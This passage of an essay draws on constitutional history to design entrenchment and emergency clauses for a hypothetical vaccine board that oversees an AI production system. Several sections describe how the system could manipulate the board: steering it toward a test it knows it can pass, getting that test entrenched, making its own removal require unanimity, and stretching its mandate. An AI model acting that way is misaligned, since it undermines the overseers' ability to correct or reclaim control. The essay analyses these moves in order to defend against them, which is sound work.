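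In 411 BC, a group of conspirators wanted to replace Athens' democracy with a council of four hundred. Thucydides writes that the first motion at an assembly outside the city allowed any Athenian to propose whatever he liked and imposed heavy penalties on anyone who sued him for it. The conspirators revealed their plan only after this motion. Five men would choose a hundred, each of the hundred would choose three more, and these four hundred would govern as they thought best. The assembly ratified the plan, in Thucydides' words, "without a single opposing voice".

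Fear explained much of the silence, since the conspirators had already murdered several opponents. But the order of the motions would have helped them even in a calmer assembly. The first motion could pass for a defence of free speech, so a democrat could have voted for it in good faith. By the time the second made the purpose of the first clear, the lawsuit that could have stopped the second was no longer available. On the vaccine board, the harmless-looking first step might be a motion that "for the duration of the outbreak, members may table any proposal by simple majority".

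The two-step attack works whenever a safeguard is easier to remove than the rule it protects. Hungary's parliament used the same gap when it deleted the four-fifths requirement with a two-thirds vote. The board can close this gap by making the six-vote clause cover itself, the notice period and every other procedural protection. Six members could still lower the threshold to four and leave the trial to a simple majority. Alf Ross considered this kind of change logically impossible.

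Ross's argument, as Suber sets it out, applies to the board as follows. The old clause makes a change valid if and only if six members vote for it. Six members vote for a new clause that makes a change valid if and only if four do. The new clause is therefore valid. But this conclusion contradicts the first premise, because the two clauses set different tests for the validity of a change. A deduction whose conclusion contradicts its own consistent premises is invalid, so for Ross the old clause can't authorise the new one.

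Ross argued that the old clause must stay among the premises even after the board has repealed it, because the new clause gets its authority from the old one. This was his answer to the objection that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. To explain how Denmark could still change its amendment clause, he supposed that an unwritten higher rule requires people to obey the existing procedure until it is used to adopt a new one.

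Suber replies that law isn't a chain of deductions. No American court has struck down an act of self-amendment, and he found no losing party who had raised the paradox, although losing parties usually try every argument they can. The board shouldn't rely on logic to protect its clause either.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a distinction that is more useful for drafting a clause. A lawmaker's power is "self-embracing" if the lawmaker can use it to limit or give away that same power. It is "continuing" if the lawmaker can use it for anything except that, so that every later lawmaker has as much power as the first. Suber argues that the paradox returns under either reading, but the two lead to different rules. The vaccine board could vote to let the system rewrite the board's procedures from now on if its power were self-embracing, but not if it were continuing.

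Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains the best-known attempt to put something beyond amendment. Its drafters remembered 1933, when parliament used the majority required to amend the Weimar constitution to let Hitler's cabinet make laws. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states. The article isn't among the provisions it protects, so read literally, it would allow a two-thirds majority in both chambers to delete it and then delete the guarantee of human dignity. German lawyers generally reject that reading because it would make the clause pointless.

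The clause has some force because the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates it. But judges have to decide what the protected principles mean. In 1970 the court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without the usual access to the courts, and three of the judges dissented. Article 146 also provides a way around the clause, because the Basic Law expires when the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

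A vaccine board could make one or two provisions unamendable and let an outside court or regulator enforce them. This stops a formal amendment and a two-step attack on those provisions, and it also stops exemptions and deferrals if the wording covers them. It doesn't stop the enforcer from reading the provisions generously, or a government from abolishing the board and founding another. Since nobody could correct an error in such a provision, it should be narrow. "The applicant may not choose who tests it" is a better candidate than "the trial lasts ninety days", because the right length of a trial could easily change.

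### Changing what the rule means

The US Senate has weakened a supermajority requirement without amending the text of the rule. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of its 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill, which is called a filibuster. The threshold was two thirds until the 1970s (Michigan Public, 2026). Ending debate on a change to the Senate's rules still takes two thirds of the senators voting, so on paper the 60-vote requirement is harder to change than a bill is to pass.

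In November 2013, the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, stated that ending debate on most nominations took only a simple majority. The presiding officer ruled that he was wrong, as the text plainly required. Reid appealed, and the Senate overturned the ruling 52 to 48, which was enough because an appeal needs only a simple majority. The written rule still contains the three-fifths threshold, but the Senate now has a precedent that it doesn't apply to those nominations.

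Both parties have since used this method, which senators call the nuclear option. In 2017 Republicans extended the exception to Supreme Court nominees, and in 2019 they cut debate after the vote from 30 hours to two for many lesser posts, according to Ballotpedia's *Filibuster and reconciliation in the United States Congress*. They created another exception in May 2025, which Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution called a further step in the Senate's "slow march to simple majority rule" in The New Republic's *Senate Republicans Flirt With Nuking the Filibuster*. That September they voted 53 to 45 to let the Senate confirm many nominees as a single group, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate Republicans invoke nuclear option to change nomination rules*.

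This is both a generous reading and a series of small cuts, and neither the 60-vote rule nor the two-thirds rule prevented it. The weak point was the appeal, which let a simple majority decide what the rule meant and so change it. The vaccine board has the same weakness if four members can overrule its chair when the chair rules that an afternoon's simulation isn't a ninety-day trial.

Even so, the 60-vote threshold for ordinary bills has survived. President Trump urged Republican senators to end it in November 2025, arguing that Democrats would do so as soon as they could, but PolitiFact noted that the senators hadn't given in. He was still pressing them in August 2026, over a voter ID bill, and Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes some senators putting their positions in writing. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. Greene's *Will Democrats Seek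 to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026) explains that this is too few to pass most bills alone but enough to override the rules, and that the party is divided over whether to do it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) counts five approaches under discussion and notes that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping change ineffective until 2029.

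Every Senate majority since 2013 has known how to end the requirement and has had the votes to do it, if it could keep its members together. Majorities seem to hold back partly because each party expects to be in the minority again and to want the filibuster then. Trump aims his argument at this reason, since there is little point in preserving a protection that the other side is about to abolish. The vaccine board has no such incentive to restrain itself, because after a permanent handover the members who voted yes will have no next term in which they need the trial rule.

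The board therefore needs to cover interpretation in the clause itself. It could require six votes for any reading that makes the rule easier to satisfy, while a single member's objection would keep the stricter reading. Or it could let an outside laboratory decide what counts as a trial, provided the applicant doesn't brief the laboratory. Precise wording also leaves less room for argument. "Ninety consecutive days operating a physical production line" is harder to satisfy with a simulation than "a ninety-day trial". But precise wording goes out of date sooner, which will give somebody a good reason to amend it.

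### Do constitutions last longer if they are hard to amend?

National constitutions provide the largest body of evidence on entrenchment. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of them last more than nineteen years. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. They also associate some design features, including flexibility, with a longer life, as a country that can't adjust its constitution may replace it.

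Ginsburg and Melton applied this to Norway, whose constitution turned 200 in 2014. By then, only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had ever reached 100. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), they thought its best feature was how easy it is to change. Norwegians have amended the text hundreds of times, even though members of parliament have to propose an amendment before a general election and the parliament elected afterwards has to pass it by a two-thirds majority.

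Norway may not be unusual in this. When Ginsburg and Melton later compared 790 constitutions, no feature of the formal amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them, and some effects were the opposite of what was expected. How often a country had amended its previous constitution, their measure of its habits, was a better predictor. Other scholars doubt that anyone can rank countries by how hard their constitutions are to amend, since courts and political customs change how a procedure works in practice. Countries also choose their own procedures, and if those that expect to need many amendments choose easy ones, it's hard to tell how much the procedure itself affects the number of amendments.

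This evidence gives a board little reason to worry about whether to require five votes or six. Whether members are used to granting changes may matter more. The evidence also gives some reason to keep a workable amendment procedure, because a government that can't get a broken rule fixed may abolish the board instead.

But survival is a poor measure of success for an evidence rule. Norway's constitution has lasted partly because Norwegians kept rewriting it, and most of them probably count that as a success. The vaccine board's rule would also survive if the board cut its trial from ninety days to ten, but it would no longer serve its purpose.

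### Entrenching a bad rule

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that entrenchment damages democracy. As Brettschneider (2008) summarises her book, she fears that it puts crucial issues beyond debate and deadens active participation. Her argument is about citizens and their laws, but a board has a similar problem. If its members can't change the trial, they have little reason to keep asking whether it is a good test, and five years later they may be defending it even though every applicant has learned to pass it.

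Someone may also get an error entrenched on purpose. In chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, King Darius's officials want to get rid of Daniel, a colleague whom the king favours, and they know he prays to his God every day. They tell the king that all the officials have agreed on a new decree, although Daniel, one of the most senior, plainly hasn't. Under the decree, anyone who petitions any god or man except the king in the next thirty days will be thrown to the lions. They ask Darius to sign it under the law of the Medes and Persians, so that nobody can change it, and he does. When they report Daniel, the king spends the rest of the day looking for a way to save him, but they remind him that the decree can't be changed. Daniel is thrown to the lions and survives only by a miracle.

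In the passage about Ulysses that Elster quotes, Spinoza cites this chapter with approval as proof that even kings worshipped as gods couldn't repeal established laws. But Darius was in a worse position than Ulysses. Ulysses chose the ropes himself, on advice from Circe, who gained nothing from tying him up. Darius let the people who wanted Daniel dead choose the rule and make it irrevocable. The thirty-day limit didn't help, because Daniel's enemies needed to catch him praying only once.

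The vaccine system could try the same thing without attacking the trial. Before anyone has applied, it could help the board write a rule based on a test that looks demanding but that the system knows it can pass. It could then recommend entrenching the test, on the grounds that this would protect the board from persuasion. If an engineer later discovered the trick, she would need six votes to change the test.

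One remedy is to make the rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen, so that four votes are enough to add another test. That would solve the engineer's problem, but it wouldn't have saved Daniel, because the decree against him was itself a new restriction. A manufacturer that wanted to keep out a better competitor could also persuade four members to add tests until no competitor could pass. The board could reduce this risk by entrenching a new requirement only after its first year. Until then, a simple majority could remove it as long as no application was pending. Darius could then have withdrawn his decree the same afternoon, if he had also been allowed to act in a pending case. Forbidding changes while a case is pending would be cruel if the rule punishes people rather than delaying a handover.

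The system might also ask the board to entrench the handover itself. Suppose it requests control that the board can take back at any time by four votes, and the board agrees after a short trial because the step is reversible. Some months later, the system proposes that taking control back should require all seven votes, so that the plants can plan ahead without political interference. The proposal looks routine and doesn't ask for a waiver, but it would let a single member whom the system had won over keep the system in charge for good. The amendment is in practice a permanent transfer, so the board should demand the same evidence for it as for any other permanent transfer.

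## Writing the emergency clause

The vaccine board may still face a real outbreak, however firmly it entrenches its trial requirement. It could allow no exceptions, write an escape clause into the rule, or keep the rule absolute on paper and expect anyone who breaks it in a real emergency to admit it and face judgment afterwards. Lawyers have argued over this choice for a century, usually about governments that want to detain people without trial or rule by decree.

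### No exception, a written exception or an open breach

The US Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that the Constitution applies equally in war and in peace, but only after the Civil War had ended. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) respects the view that emergencies justify no exceptions, but expects it to collapse under pressure. He argues that if obeying the law seems to leave a government helpless after a terrorist attack, politicians will set the law aside and voters will applaud them.

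Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, found that countries whose constitutions lack emergency provisions declare emergencies significantly more often than countries whose constitutions have them. This is a raw comparison, so other differences between the countries may explain it. But leaving emergency provisions out of a constitution evidently doesn't stop governments from declaring emergencies.

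A rule that can't define every emergency can still settle who may declare one, who may cancel it and when it lapses. The German jurist Carl Schmitt was therefore wrong to infer that no text can control an emergency because no law can describe every emergency in advance. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that somebody has to decide when an emergency exists, and that this person stands above the law. The vaccine system makes a small version of this argument when it says that nobody had such an outbreak in mind.

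The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter was more hopeful. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that democracies sometimes have to concentrate power to survive, and he listed eleven conditions for doing so safely. For example, the person who will hold the emergency powers shouldn't decide when they begin or end. But somebody has to enforce these conditions against an executive that has just gained extraordinary powers.

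Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that legal conditions achieve little. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it knows more and acts faster, and they doubt that fear systematically makes governments choose worse policies. They add in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that elections and public opinion restrain a modern president far more than law does. Their argument is most convincing for a government that wants roughly what its citizens want. It gives a board no reason to defer to an applicant, because the applicant's superior knowledge makes its claims hard to check and the applicant never faces election.

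In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Gross proposed that officials facing a catastrophe should break the law openly if they must, then let the public ratify or condemn what they did. He wants officials to hesitate because they can't know beforehand how the public will judge them. He distrusts written exceptions because they encourage people to believe that emergency measures will stay separate from ordinary law. In *Models of extra-legality* (2009), Gross and Ní Aoláin contrasted this proposal with "Business as Usual", which refuses exceptions, and "accommodation", which fits them into the law.

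Ackerman objects that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up the panic that leads the public to ratify their actions. The vaccine board has a simpler reason to reject the idea. If it hands over permanent control on day ten and the public condemns the decision on day sixty, the members may lose their jobs, but the system will still control the plants.

Ackerman wants a written exception with a modest purpose. He argues that terrorists can't destroy an established Western democracy, but they can cause a panic that politicians then use to impose permanent restrictions. A short emergency regime would let the government calm people and try to prevent a second attack, and would then lapse. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticise the trend of setting the Constitution aside in times of peril, even in the name of protecting it. A separate emergency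 regime does give politicians powers they may use often.

A written exception to an evidence rule still seems better than the alternatives, because the board can set its conditions before anyone has applied. Much depends on how the board drafts it.

### Who declares the emergency?

The Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to use it. In a crisis, as Ackerman explains, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the Republic's chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment couldn't choose himself, so he lost power by declaring an emergency and had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had wide military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and couldn't start an offensive war. He also had to leave office within six months. About ninety men held the post over three centuries, and none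 overstayed. Much of this record comes from historians who wrote long afterward, so it may make the system look more orderly than it was.

The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office 120 years later, when he had just won a civil war and both consuls were dead. The assembly passed a law, proposed by an interim official, that made Sulla dictator with no time limit so that he could write laws and reorganise the state. He gave up the office voluntarily. Julius Caesar's first dictatorship, in 49 BC, lasted eleven days, long enough to hold elections. He received the office for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC, weeks before a group of senators killed him.

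Sulla and Caesar didn't need a loophole, because each had an army and nobody was in a position to refuse. But they also expanded the dictator's job to rebuilding the state. This gave them a reason to drop the six-month limit, which may be long enough to fight off an invasion but is hardly long enough to rebuild a state. A vaccine system could do the same by describing its task as reforming the country's vaccine supply rather than ending one outbreak.

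The vaccine board could copy the rule that kept consuls from appointing themselves. If an outbreak justified emergency production, someone other than the applicant would run the plants, such as the current managers or a rival manufacturer. The applicant could still warn the board about the outbreak, and the warning would be more believable because the applicant had nothing to gain. This arrangement would delay the vaccine if the applicant really were the only party able to produce it in ten days.

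### What counts as an emergency?

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution let the president take the necessary measures if public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, without delay, and cancel his measures if it told him to. The article left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

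By a common count, the first president, Friedrich Ebert, used the article 136 times. Many of these decrees dealt with uprisings and probably helped the republic survive its first years. But he also used the article for economic measures during the hyperinflation of 1923, so "public security and order" came to cover the economy as well.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to balance the budget. President Paul von Hindenburg put the plan into force by decree, and the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 44 and then 66. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree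 suspending civil liberties, and it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

The drafters let the president interpret the conditions for using his emergency powers. They gave parliament a veto, but another article let the president dissolve parliament. Precise wording would have helped with the conditions, though the drafters could hardly have foreseen hyperinflation in 1919.

A vague trigger also lets people use a real or alleged problem to justify measures that don't fit it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency, saying the country produced too little energy. Diamond (2026) writes in *One Emergency After Another* that federal agencies used the declaration to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration tried to block wind power. Diamond works for an environmental law centre and opposes the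 policy, but a government mainly worried about an energy shortage would have little reason to block wind farms.

### When does it end?

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force. As Little recounts, one was President Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* summarises the new procedure. The president must announce an emergency publicly, and Congress can overturn it. The Act also sets a one-year sunset, which means the emergency lapses after a year unless someone renews it.

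The president can renew an emergency himself by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, at least 47 of which were clearly still in force on that date. Of those, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest began on 14 November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it to November 2027, on the grounds that relations had not yet returned to normal. Two months before that notice, the president renewed the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In August he had also declared a new one over electricity grid equipment linked to 24 embargoed countries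 (Powell, 2026, *Donald Trump Issues Order on 24 Nations, Trump Declares A National Emergency*).

An emergency's age alone doesn't prove abuse. Most of the old emergencies serve as the legal basis for sanctions, and a president who let one lapse might have to unfreeze a warlord's assets. But these are long-term policies, and the yearly renewal has become a formality. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, one of the Iran emergencies lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it anyway.

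The Act originally gave Congress a check on the president by letting both houses end an emergency without his consent. Diamond explains that the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency that the president wants to continue. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies, the Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden signed that resolution in 2023.

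In November 2026 the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed that emergency powers have short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Congressional approval matters most, because an expiry date is a real limit only if the powers lapse when nobody acts and whoever holds them can't renew them alone.

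### Making each renewal harder

Renewal by a legislature can become a habit too. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Israel had been in an official state of emergency since its creation, because its parliament could extend the emergency indefinitely by a simple majority. He proposes what he calls a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each renewal needs more votes than the last. In a parliament of 100 members, it would work like this:

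| Period | Approval needed | Votes in favour | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week (two weeks if parliament isn't sitting) | Executive alone | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 80 | 21 |

After about six months, 21 members can end the emergency against the wishes of the other 79. Ackerman expects this to change behaviour earlier too. A government that will soon need opposition votes has reason to use its powers carefully. Legislators afraid of looking weak can vote yes straight after an attack and no four months later, when they can say they gave the government its chance. But the approaching vote also tempts the government to hide its mistakes, so he wants the opposition to have guaranteed access to information.

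On the seven-member vaccine board, the same percentages would require four members to vote yes the first time, five the second and third times, and six from then on. Suppose the superior persuader wins over each member as often as before (80 percent of the time when the emergency is unwarranted, 90 percent when it is warranted), and members judge afresh at every vote. After seven votes, about a year in, the escalator would have ended 92 percent of the unwarranted emergencies, but also 51 percent of the warranted ones.

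It is generous, though, to assume that members judge afresh at each vote. If they never change their minds, an emergency would never end once the system had won over six of them at the start, which it does in 58 percent of its bad cases and 85 percent of its good ones. The escalator therefore needs new information between votes, such as case counts from hospitals or a report from the engineers at the plants.

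The clause also needs a rule against declaring a new emergency on nearly the same grounds as the last one. Six of the 91 American declarations, dating from 1983 to 2001, have the same title, "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Under Ackerman's scheme, a government that couldn't find 80 votes to extend an emergency could declare a new one and need only 51. Raising the threshold with each vote also can't limit a permanent handover, which takes effect after the first vote, when the threshold is lowest.

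### Who can stop it quickly?

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition of paralysing the state and spoke of pro-North Korean forces. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But Article 77 of the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it, so 151 of the 300 could overrule him.

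Police and soldiers tried to keep Assembly members out, and some members climbed the fence. By about one in the morning, 190 had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about half past four. The Assembly impeached him eleven days after he declared it, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

Yoon decided on the exception, as Schmitt's sovereign does, and lost within six hours. Politics partly explains his defeat, as Posner and Vermeule could argue, since crowds gathered outside parliament and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. But Article 77 also made it clear to everyone, including the soldiers, which vote would settle the matter. Unlike Hindenburg, Yoon also had no power to dissolve the parliament that could overrule him.

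It was still a close call, because the veto depended on 151 people getting through a police line. A board could make its emergency measures easier to stop than to start by letting any two members, or an outside regulator, suspend them immediately. Those people would need a way to meet and give orders without using the applicant's systems. The plants would also need staff who could carry out an order to stop.

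### Germany's debt brake

People will look for ways around an emergency clause even if it names its trigger, requires a vote and has a strong court to enforce it. In 2009 Germany wrote a limit on government borrowing, the debt brake, into its constitution. It limits the federal government's structural deficit, which is the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of GDP. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house, can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances. They must adopt a repayment plan at the same time.

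The Bundestag suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The government turned out not to need €60 billion of the pandemic borrowing authorised for 2021. In early 2022 a new governing coalition moved this unused borrowing permission to a climate fund by passing a supplementary budget for 2021. It argued that climate investment would help the economy recover from the pandemic. Members of the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies challenged the supplementary budget in the Federal Constitutional Court.

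The court struck down the transfer on 15 November 2023. It gave parliament considerable room to judge whether an emergency existed and how to deal with it. But the borrowing had to be a response to the emergency, and parliament hadn't adequately explained the connection. The longer ago the emergency began, the more explanation the court expected. It also ruled that the government couldn't carry one year's emergency borrowing permission over to later years, and that parliament had passed the 2021 budget too late.

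The pandemic in this case was real and met the definition of an emergency, so a precise trigger wouldn't have stopped the transfer. The court asked whether the measure addressed the emergency, and the vaccine board could require the same test in its own clause. A real outbreak might justify thirty days of emergency production, but the system would struggle to explain why it justifies control thirty years from now.

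The ruling left the government's plans far short of money, and the coalition broke up in November 2024 after a long fight over the budget. In the election of February 2025, the far-right AfD and the socialist Left Party together won more than a third of the seats, enough to block any constitutional amendment, but the old Bundestag kept its full powers until the new one met. The Christian Democrats had gone to court over €60 billion and campaigned as defenders of the debt brake. They now agreed with the Social Democrats and the Greens to loosen it in the old parliament.

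After the Constitutional Court refused to stop the session, the Bundestag passed the amendment on 18 March 2025, a week before the new members took their seats. The upper house approved it three days later. The amendment exempted defence and related spending above 1 percent of GDP from the limit and created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

Supporters had a serious argument, since Europeans had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. The procedure was also lawful. But the same majority would have been much harder to find in the newly elected parliament. Once the court had narrowed the emergency clause, politicians who wanted to borrow had to amend the rule through the ordinary procedure, and they did so while they still had the votes. A vaccine board could bar members from changing the rule once their successors have been chosen. It should expect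 the system to recognize a last chance to change the rule as quickly as the German parties did.

### Do governments use easier powers more?

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared emergency clauses across countries, looking separately at how easily a government can declare an emergency and what powers it then gains. Their 2018 study covers 1985 to 2014, when at least 137 countries declared an emergency at least once. Governments that could declare one more easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. One possible reason is that a government facing a revolt will act regardless of the procedure. If so, procedural hurdles do the most good when a government would declare an emergency out of convenience rather than desperation.

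Stronger emergency powers don't seem to have saved lives. Between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters killed more people, relative to the number affected, in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. But the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so some other feature of these countries might be responsible. In their study of terrorism, *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that states of emergency generally led to substantially more repression. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further attacks, though they may have declared it because they expected more.

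Governments also break the rules they have. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declared emergencies (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful emergencies were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. An extra requirement gives a government one more rule to break, so a count of breaches doesn't show whether the requirement did any good.

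The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies in 2020 and 2021, and that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. In *This Time is Different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that many governments issued executive decrees instead of declaring an emergency, and that many used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

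These findings suggest that a board should worry more about the powers its clause grants than about the number of signatures it requires. But they are correlations across very different countries, and governments differ from a vaccine board in many ways.

### A clause for the vaccine board

The board's emergency clause could begin with a trigger that outsiders verify. For example, two foreign health agencies would each have to confirm, from hospital records, at least 500 cases in a week. The agencies would report the number of cases without advising on a response. A numerical trigger will miss some real emergencies, such as a contaminated batch that ruins the country's existing stock, so the board could list a few of these in advance.

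Once the agencies had confirmed the trigger, the clause would allow only reversible measures. The board might allow the supervised thirty days from the earlier example, but at only two plants, which its engineers could take back at any hour. It could never transfer permanent control under this clause, however bad the outbreak. Reversibility also needs testing, because it may be lost during the thirty days as experienced staff leave or the system rearranges the production lines so that no one on staff understands them. The engineers could take a plant back for one shift every week to prove that they still can.

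The permission would lapse on day thirty. The board could renew it once, with six votes and new case numbers from the agencies, and the same outbreak couldn't trigger the clause again. Just before the deadline, the system will probably argue that stopping would waste a half-finished batch, so the clause could let the engineers finish any batch already under way.

The system might also ask to count its thirty days towards the ninety-day trial. Those days would be good evidence if an outside body recorded how the system performed. But if they counted automatically, every applicant would have a reason to look for an emergency. The board could let the outside body decide whether to count them, and still require both independent tests in full.

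Finally, the clause would require people who took no part in the decision to review it and publish, within three months, whether the case numbers were right, what the emergency production achieved and which of the system's claims turned out to be false. Gross's idea of judging officials afterwards works better here than it would after a permanent handover, because the board would still control the plants and could act on the result. The reviewers should also examine refusals, or board members will learn that only approvals can get them into trouble. Over several outbreaks, the board would also learn from the reviews how often it had been wrong when an applicant convinced it.

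## Five requests for an exception and how overseers answered them

Official inquiries have already produced real reviews like those the vaccine board plans to publish. They examined five requests for an overseer to relax a rule, made by an energy company's finance chief, a nuclear plant's owner, a bank's traders, the managers of a rocket booster and the staff of an American president. The overseers gave way in four cases and refused in one. None of the cases involved an AI system, but in most of them the people asking knew more than the people deciding.

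### Enron exempts its finance chief

Enron, a Texas energy trader, forbade its employees to profit personally from any company that did business with it. The chief executive could make an exception after finding that an arrangement wouldn't harm Enron's interests. In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, wanted to run and partly own an investment fund called LJM1, which would trade with Enron. The chief executive, Kenneth Lay, agreed and asked the board to ratify his decision.

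*Senate Prints 107-70*, a U.S. Senate investigation from July 2002, shows how quickly the board granted the exception. The directors received the proposal by fax three days before a one-hour telephone meeting, which also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant. Enron's shares in an internet company had risen from $10 million to about $300 million, and it had already reported the gain as earnings. Fastow's fund would supposedly protect Enron against a fall in the share price at no cost and pay it $50 million. The quarter ended two days after the meeting, and one director later explained that the company hadn't wanted to close its books without this protection. Directors also cited an outside accounting firm's opinion that the deal was fair, but the firm delivered it in August, after the deal had gone through.

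In October 1999 Fastow asked for a second waiver, for a larger fund called LJM2. This time he had a better argument, which was that a buyer who already knew Enron's assets could purchase them faster and more cheaply than a stranger. The Powers report (2002), which a special committee of Enron's board produced after the scandal broke, accepts that this was a legitimate potential advantage. The directors discussed the conflict of interest at length and approved the fund with safeguards. Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer would have to approve every deal, and the board's audit committee would review them once a year. When the board granted a third waiver in October 2000, it added quarterly reviews and a check on Fastow's pay.

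Nearly all these safeguards relied on Enron's managers to report honestly and in full. For the first annual review, the audit committee received one sheet that described eight of the ten deals in ten words or fewer each, and spent 15 to 30 minutes on it. In at least 13 transactions, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow. The director responsible for checking Fastow's pay asked a personnel officer for the figures twice, without naming Fastow because he didn't want to start gossip, and then let the matter drop. A year later, after a newspaper reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million, two directors telephoned him and learned that the figure was $45 million.

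Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, might have provided an independent check. Before the board first voted, one of Andersen's accounting specialists had written "Conflicts galore" about the idea, and the partner in charge of Enron's audit agreed. But the partner's solution was to insist on the board's approval. The board's finance committee then counted Andersen's review among its reasons for approving LJM2, so each was relying on the other to object.

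The Senate investigators blamed the directors because they had enough information to know they should ask for more. Powers and a fellow committee member, Raymond Troubh, blamed them somewhat less because managers had withheld important facts. In May 2000, for example, Fastow told the finance committee that LJM2 expected a return of about 18 percent, but in October he told his own investors 51 percent. Powers and Troubh still concluded that the board should never have approved a conflict of interest that needed so many controls. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The waivers were only part of the cause, though unwinding one group of deals with LJM2 had cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

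At the Senate hearing, two directors maintained that they had "applied" the code of conduct rather than waived it, although the board had been explicitly asked for a waiver in all three presentations.

### Davis-Besse puts off an inspection

In early 2001, engineers in South Carolina found cracks in the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of a nuclear reactor. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting the reactor down. In August the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

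Twelve plants were in the two highest-risk groups, and ten of them inspected or agreed to do so on time. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. The agency's inspector general later reconstructed the negotiations in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). The company argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might disrupt the region's winter electricity supply and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It also said its inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000 showed that the lid was sound.

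None of this convinced the NRC's staff at first. The company's photographs of the lid were too poor to prove much, and cracks had turned up at all six other plants of the same make. The staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, and on 21 November the agency's chief executive sent it to the commissioners. About six days later, a senior NRC official called the head of FirstEnergy's nuclear company and asked whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary.

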